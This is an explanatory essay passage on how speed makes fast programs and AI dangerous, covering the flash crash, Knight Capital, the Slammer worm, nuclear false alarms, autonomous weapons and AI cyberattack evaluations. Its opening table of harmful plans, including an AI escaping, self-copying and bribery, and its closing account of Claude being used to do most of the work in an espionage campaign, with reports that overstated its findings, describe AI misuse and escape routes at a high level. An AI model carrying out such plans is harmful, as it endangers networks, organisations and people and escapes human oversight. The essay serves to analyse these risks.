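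The most important reply to Kelly about the danger of a fast mind is that a system as good as the best human researchers could use its speed to find better ways of training AI. Its successor might then differ from it in more than speed. Speed would have made a change of method possible, as it did when AlphaZero learned chess, and the new system might need fewer of the slow experiments that held back the old one.

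### Which harmful plans would have to wait

A fast system could use its full speed on the purely computational steps of a plan, but on the other steps it would have to wait for machines, people, living things or materials.

| Step in a harmful plan | What the system waits for | What a speed-up of 10,000 times changes |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for flaws in a program it has a copy of | Its own computation | Nearly the whole time taken |
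| Breaking into other computers over a network | Replies from those computers, often within a second | The planning between replies |
| Deceiving or bribing somebody | A person to read, decide and act, from minutes to weeks | The quality of each message |
| Developing a new disease | Cells and animals, from days to months | The choice and interpretation of experiments |
| Building an army of robots | Mines, factories and transport, for months or years | The designs and the organisation |

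A fast program would wait least when carrying out plans aimed at computers, such as stealing money or data, disabling networked systems, or copying itself to other machines. The escape of Vinge's captive is mostly this kind of plan if the lock on his door is software. If he has to persuade a guard to open it, he must wait for the guard, although he has plenty of time to choose his words.

Killing everyone is harder to do with computation alone, because it would take something physical, such as a disease or weapons. Kelly's objection is strongest here. Waiting would also give people a chance to notice, since laboratories keep records of orders and new factories are visible, and an accomplice may change his mind.

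Having to wait does not make such a plan safe for everyone else, however. A system that has to let a culture grow for a week could run a hundred other experiments meanwhile if it had access to enough laboratories. It might not need many experiments if people had already published the results of the important ones. If the weapon already exists and a computer controls it, the system doesn't have to build anything.

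The plan also only needs to be faster than the response. *Superintelligence 5* observes that organisations often move slowly compared with the people in them. A shop assistant can try to stop a thief at once, but the company may take months or years to work out its policy on theft. If a government needs three months to recognise a new kind of attack and agree on what to do, a six-week plan will succeed before the government acts, even if the system behind it spends nearly all of that time waiting for deliveries.

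## Fast programs that did harm without being intelligent

A program with no plan can still act too fast for people to stop it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned of this in a December 1959 lecture, which the journal *Science* published the following May.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build, given enough time, but they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall too late to avoid hitting it. People could therefore lose control of a machine that is no more intelligent than they are.

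People who cannot follow what a machine is doing will not know when to turn it off. Wiener compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they cannot feel where their limbs are. In another of his examples, a bottle factory runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is not especially fast, but the owner finds out what is happening too slowly to stop it in time. If nobody can interrupt a machine in time, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

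Wiener also mentioned checkers programs that learned from their games and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Arthur Samuel, who had written the best-known one at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He added that, apart from the occasional malfunction, a machine puts out only what somebody has put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's. He did not change his mind, and in later comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he called the warnings an "obsession with the dangers of automation".

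Samuel was right that the machines wanted nothing, but Wiener's warning does not depend on machines having desires. If a machine only carries out what people put into it, it also carries out their mistakes, as many times as it runs. Samuel's reply also does little to help programmers predict what a program will do, since the programmers who lost to their own checkers programs had written every rule those programs followed.

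### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of their report.

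The trouble began with the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's sales target was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% |
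| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their normal prices |

The 9% rule made the program sell faster when it should have slowed down. Suppose traders exchange 50,000 contracts in one minute. The program's target for the next minute is then 4,500. If the buyers immediately resell to each other and volume doubles, the target rises to 9,000, although nobody new wants to own any. Something like this happened at 2:45, when high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) traded over 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

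The high-frequency traders' programs seem to have worked as usual. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared trading on 6 May with the three days before and found that the most active of these firms followed the same pattern when prices collapsed. The firms that normally bought and quickly resold contracts never held more than 6,000 between them, or 8% of what the selling program was trying to sell, so they could pass the contracts around but not absorb them.

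The same firm had sold as many contracts once before, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000. In May 2010 it sold 75,000 in 20 minutes, at least 15 times as fast. The earlier sale also used a different method, with some orders placed by hand and programs that took account of price and time. The damage in 2010 required both speed and a program that ignored price. A fast program that adjusted to the price could have slowed its selling when the price fell, and a slow program that ignored the price would have given more buyers time to arrive.

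### How a trading halt works

The exchange, run by CME Group, had a safeguard that paused trading if the next trades would move the price too far. CME Group's executive chairman, Duffy (2010), told the US Senate that the E-mini had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried none out. It then set an opening price from the waiting orders, as it does every morning, and let trading continue.

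In normal trading, a seller who wants to sell at once must accept the best offer available, however low. During a pause, slower buyers have time to make competing offers. CME Group (2010) said the pause ultimately led to the rally that followed. It was praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also thought the pause had helped. One event cannot show whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

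Five seconds is long enough for a trader to notice a bargain and for another program to reset itself, but hardly long enough to investigate. People needed more time in the second part of the crash, when individual shares collapsed. Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically after a large price move so that staff could work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of the shares.

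Each firm's pause was sensible, but selling continued. With few buyers left, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, placeholder prices that dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Investors who had sold at 50% below the 2:40 price did not have their trades cancelled.

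A halt therefore has to stop both sides. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms", and the SEC soon began testing one. It stopped all US trading in a share for five minutes if the share's price moved 10% within five minutes. According to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, regulators also banned the placeholder prices, and later rules block trades outside a band around the share's recent average price.

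### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Two years later, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, nearly destroyed itself with an error that a careful clerk would have caught. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones to send to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces what went wrong.

An old function in this program counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003, and in 2005 moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether the function still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new software, which reused the signal that had once switched the old function on. A technician left the new software off one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On 1 August, seven servers filled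 orders correctly, but on the eighth the signal started the old function, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

Knight's program turned 212 small orders into over four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

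Senior staff saw the shares piling up soon after the market opened, but they could not tell where the shares came from because the account also held shares from other sources. Like Wiener's patients with ataxia, they lacked reliable feedback. Trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then started the old function too, and the losses grew. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians searched for the fault while the program kept trading.

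Knight had a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to the program that sent the orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have stopped the trading almost at once, without any understanding of the fault.

Knight's staff also had plenty of time to act before the harm began. The market opened at 9:30, and from about 8:01 that morning Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old function. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". In a slower system, a clerk who forgot that an order was complete might send it a dozen more times before a colleague asked why.

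### Slammer and the arithmetic of doubling

Knight's error grew steadily, but a computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, can spread exponentially. The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, appeared early on 25 January 2003, UTC. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Infections by Code Red, a 2001 worm, took about 37 minutes to double.

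The table shows how long each would take to spread from one machine if it kept doubling at its early rate.

| Infected machines | Slammer | Code Red |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 seconds | 4.1 hours |
| 1,000 | 85 seconds | 6.1 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 minute 53 seconds | 8.2 hours |
| 75,000 | 2 minutes 18 seconds | 10 hours |

Neither worm could keep up this pace to the end, because a worm finds fewer new machines to infect as it spreads. Slammer also slowed after about three minutes because it sent out so many copies of itself that they congested the network. It still infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all.

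If the number of infections doubles every *d* seconds and people respond *r* seconds later, they face

2<sup>*r*/*d*</sup>

times as many infected machines as when they started. An administrator who needed an hour to respond to Code Red in its early stages would find that it had tripled. With Slammer, a single minute's delay meant about 130 times as many infections. Working twice as fast would have been a real help against Code Red and almost none against Slammer.

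Both worms looked for machines to infect by trying internet addresses at random. Code Red waited for each machine to reply before going on, while Slammer was small enough to send itself whole in a single message without waiting for a reply. A machine infected with Slammer could therefore try about 4,000 addresses a second on average. Only about one internet address in 57,000 belonged to a machine that Slammer could infect, but at that rate a copy would reach one about every 14 seconds on average. The worm could spread without a good method for choosing targets because each wrong guess took almost no time.

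Slammer spread too fast for people to stop it. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved the network, but by then it had reached almost every machine it could. People could have prevented most of the damage by installing a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier. Slammer's speed did not give it a wider reach, since the slower Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines, nearly five times as many.

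Slammer carried no instructions to destroy anything, but its traffic alone contributed to cancelled flights and failed cash machines, and it disabled data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, concluded that defences against such worms must work automatically. The writer Scaruffi (2018), in *The Dangers of Machine Intelligence*, also proposes automatic defences against other fast programs. He suggests speed limits for machines, with only the programs that enforce those limits allowed to run faster.

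An automatic stop could work well, as Knight's unconnected limit shows, but it is also a fast program without much intelligence and can do harm itself. In 2010, trading firms' automatic pauses helped drain the stock market of buyers. Blocking Slammer was fairly safe because the worm used a channel that few people needed for anything important. If it had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm itself, as Moore and colleagues point out.

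### From a costly failure to a threat to humanity

None of these failures came close to threatening humanity. Exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades of the flash crash, other traders gained part of what Knight lost, and administrators could repair the computers that Slammer infected. A more destructive worm might kill people by shutting down hospitals or power stations, but most people would survive and could rebuild what it had damaged.

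A similar failure could threaten humanity only if the program were connected to something capable of destruction on that scale, nobody had a chance to interrupt it before it acted, and the damage could not be undone. The program would not have to be intelligent. Unlike Vinge's fast captive, it would not have to look for a way out, because somebody would already have given it the means to cause the damage.

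Nuclear weapons provide the destructive power, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Whether people can interrupt the process before then depends on how governments set it up. In 1960, Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such machines could not learn from real nuclear wars, so they would have to train on war games. He warned that if the rules of the game did not match what a country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

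### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack. Somebody had let data from a test scenario into the live warning system. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers meanwhile checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Within about six minutes they had concluded that the alarm was false. (Knight made the same kind of mistake in October 2011, when it left test data in a live trading system and lost nearly $7.5 million.)

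The second alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983, at a bunker south of Moscow. A new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm because he did not trust the new system and reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radar could not yet have confirmed or ruled out an attack, and he later said he had been far from certain. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

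Both alarms were false, and waiting let better evidence arrive. Petrov also contributed judgement, much as a person working out a shell's path by hand would have noticed it going underground. A programmer could have written a rule treating a first strike of five missiles as unlikely, but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand. It is harder to say how close the world came to war, because Petrov could not launch anything and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. But a system that launched automatically on the satellites' signal would have started a war by mistake in 1983.

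A missile launched from the other side of the world takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 15 or less. If it takes ten minutes to detect and confirm an attack and ten more to get an order to the missile crews, a leader facing the 30-minute missile has ten minutes to decide whether to launch before it lands. Computers that confirmed or dismissed the attack in five minutes would leave fifteen. Speed can therefore make a nuclear mistake less likely, provided that governments give people the extra time to decide instead of acting sooner. A government whose weapons can survive an attack can also wait to see whether the missiles land.

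### Human control of launch

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over such decisions. Russia had made no comparable public commitment by then. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed its leaders. By most accounts, Perimeter still relies on officers in a bunker for the final launch.

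These are political statements, and none of them lets one country inspect another's command system. They also leave open how much the human in the loop can do. An officer with three minutes to decide and a single screen has little more control than Knight's staff had, even if the rules require a human signature. A commitment to human control is worth much less without separate sensors and enough time to consult them, both of which the officers had in 1979.

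### Bishop's argument about artificial stupidity

Mark Bishop, an AI researcher and member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks that weapons without much intelligence could still cause a catastrophe. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, he responds to the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that machines might redesign themselves and leave people behind. Bishop does not believe that computers will ever match the whole human mind. He argues that they lack understanding, citing Searle's Chinese room, as well as consciousness and mathematical insight.

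He fears weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. If two such systems faced each other, each could respond to the other's moves in ways that made the situation worse, much as trading programs did with prices in 2010. He thinks this could quickly turn a dangerous situation into a disaster. If so, one could regard AI as a threat to humanity's existence without supposing that it will ever be more intelligent than us.

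Suppose one side's drones treat a radar beam as the start of an attack and fire at the radar. The other side's defences treat the shot as an attack and fire at the drones' base. Each program has followed its instructions, and two governments that wanted no fight may learn of it only after people have died. There is some evidence that this can happen, though it comes from a war game that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, ran with autonomous weapons. They reported in 2020 that the weapons' speed had led to escalation that the players did not intend.

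But a battle between machines would have to escalate much further to end humanity. Unlike a worm, which can copy itself without limit, drones run out of fuel and ammunition. If the weapons are conventional and have no link to nuclear ones, escalation requires a decision by someone who may have hours or days to think, send messages or call a halt. Machines can also make restraint easier. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

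Bishop is probably right that unintelligent weapons could start a war, and a war between nuclear powers could end very badly. His argument shows less about what happens after the first exchange, when people can again decide what to do. They may decide badly, particularly if they believe the other side attacked on purpose. The danger would be much greater if a government connected autonomous weapons directly to its nuclear forces, which the commitments on human control are meant to prevent.

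As with the Chinese room, the danger does not depend on whether machines understand. If Bishop is wrong and machines can understand, autonomous weapons might be better at avoiding such mistakes, or better at winning a war that someone started deliberately.

### Attacks that need skill

Slammer repeated one attack that worked on every machine with the same flaw. Breaking into a particular organisation is harder, because the intruder has to learn how its network is arranged and adapt to what they find. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network on which such an attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 16 steps on average, and that the company's newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

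In a long attack, even a small chance of failure at each step makes overall success unlikely. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a system that managed each one 90% of the time would finish all 32 in about 3% of its attempts, and one that managed each 96% of the time would finish in 27%, though real steps differ in difficulty. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate closely, so Mythos Preview's true rate on this network could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 65%.

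A faster machine could make up for a lower success rate by trying again. Ten attempts at 3% would give the weaker system about a 26% chance of finishing at least once. This would work on the institute's simulated network, which had no defenders to notice a failed attempt. In a real organisation, a failed attempt may set off an alarm and end the attack. Slammer could fail tens of thousands of times for each success because, unlike many intruders, it did not need to stay hidden.

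The institute also compared the effect of better models with that of more computation on the same simulated network. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, a model of 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% across the institute's tests, so ten times as much computation helped, but changing the model helped far more. Slammer could not have got past the first step at any speed, because it had no way of using what it found there.

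In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six important decisions in each operation. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, a pace that Anthropic said human hackers could not match.

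This pace mainly let a small group target many organisations at once, which would otherwise have taken a large staff or much more time. It also left defenders less time between steps. But sending several requests a second was not new, since an infected machine in 2003 could send thousands. The program's new ability was to read the replies, work out which information was valuable and choose what to do next. Without that ability, the speed would have produced only useless traffic.

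People still slowed the campaign down. If they did 10 to 20% of the work at their old pace, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to between five and ten times, even if Claude's share took no time. This is a rough estimate, because a share of the work is not the same as a share of the time. Claude's reports also sometimes included login details that did not work, or public information presented as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

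The account comes from Anthropic alone, and outside security researchers complained that it gave too little technical detail for them to verify it. Anthropic also has an interest in presenting its models as powerful, though it had no obvious reason to advertise that spies had misused them. Anthropic said it took ten days to map the full extent of the operation, during which it banned accounts and warned the affected organisations. That would have been far too slow against Slammer, but it was soon enough to be useful here because the attackers had to find a different way into each organisation and wait for people to approve the important steps.
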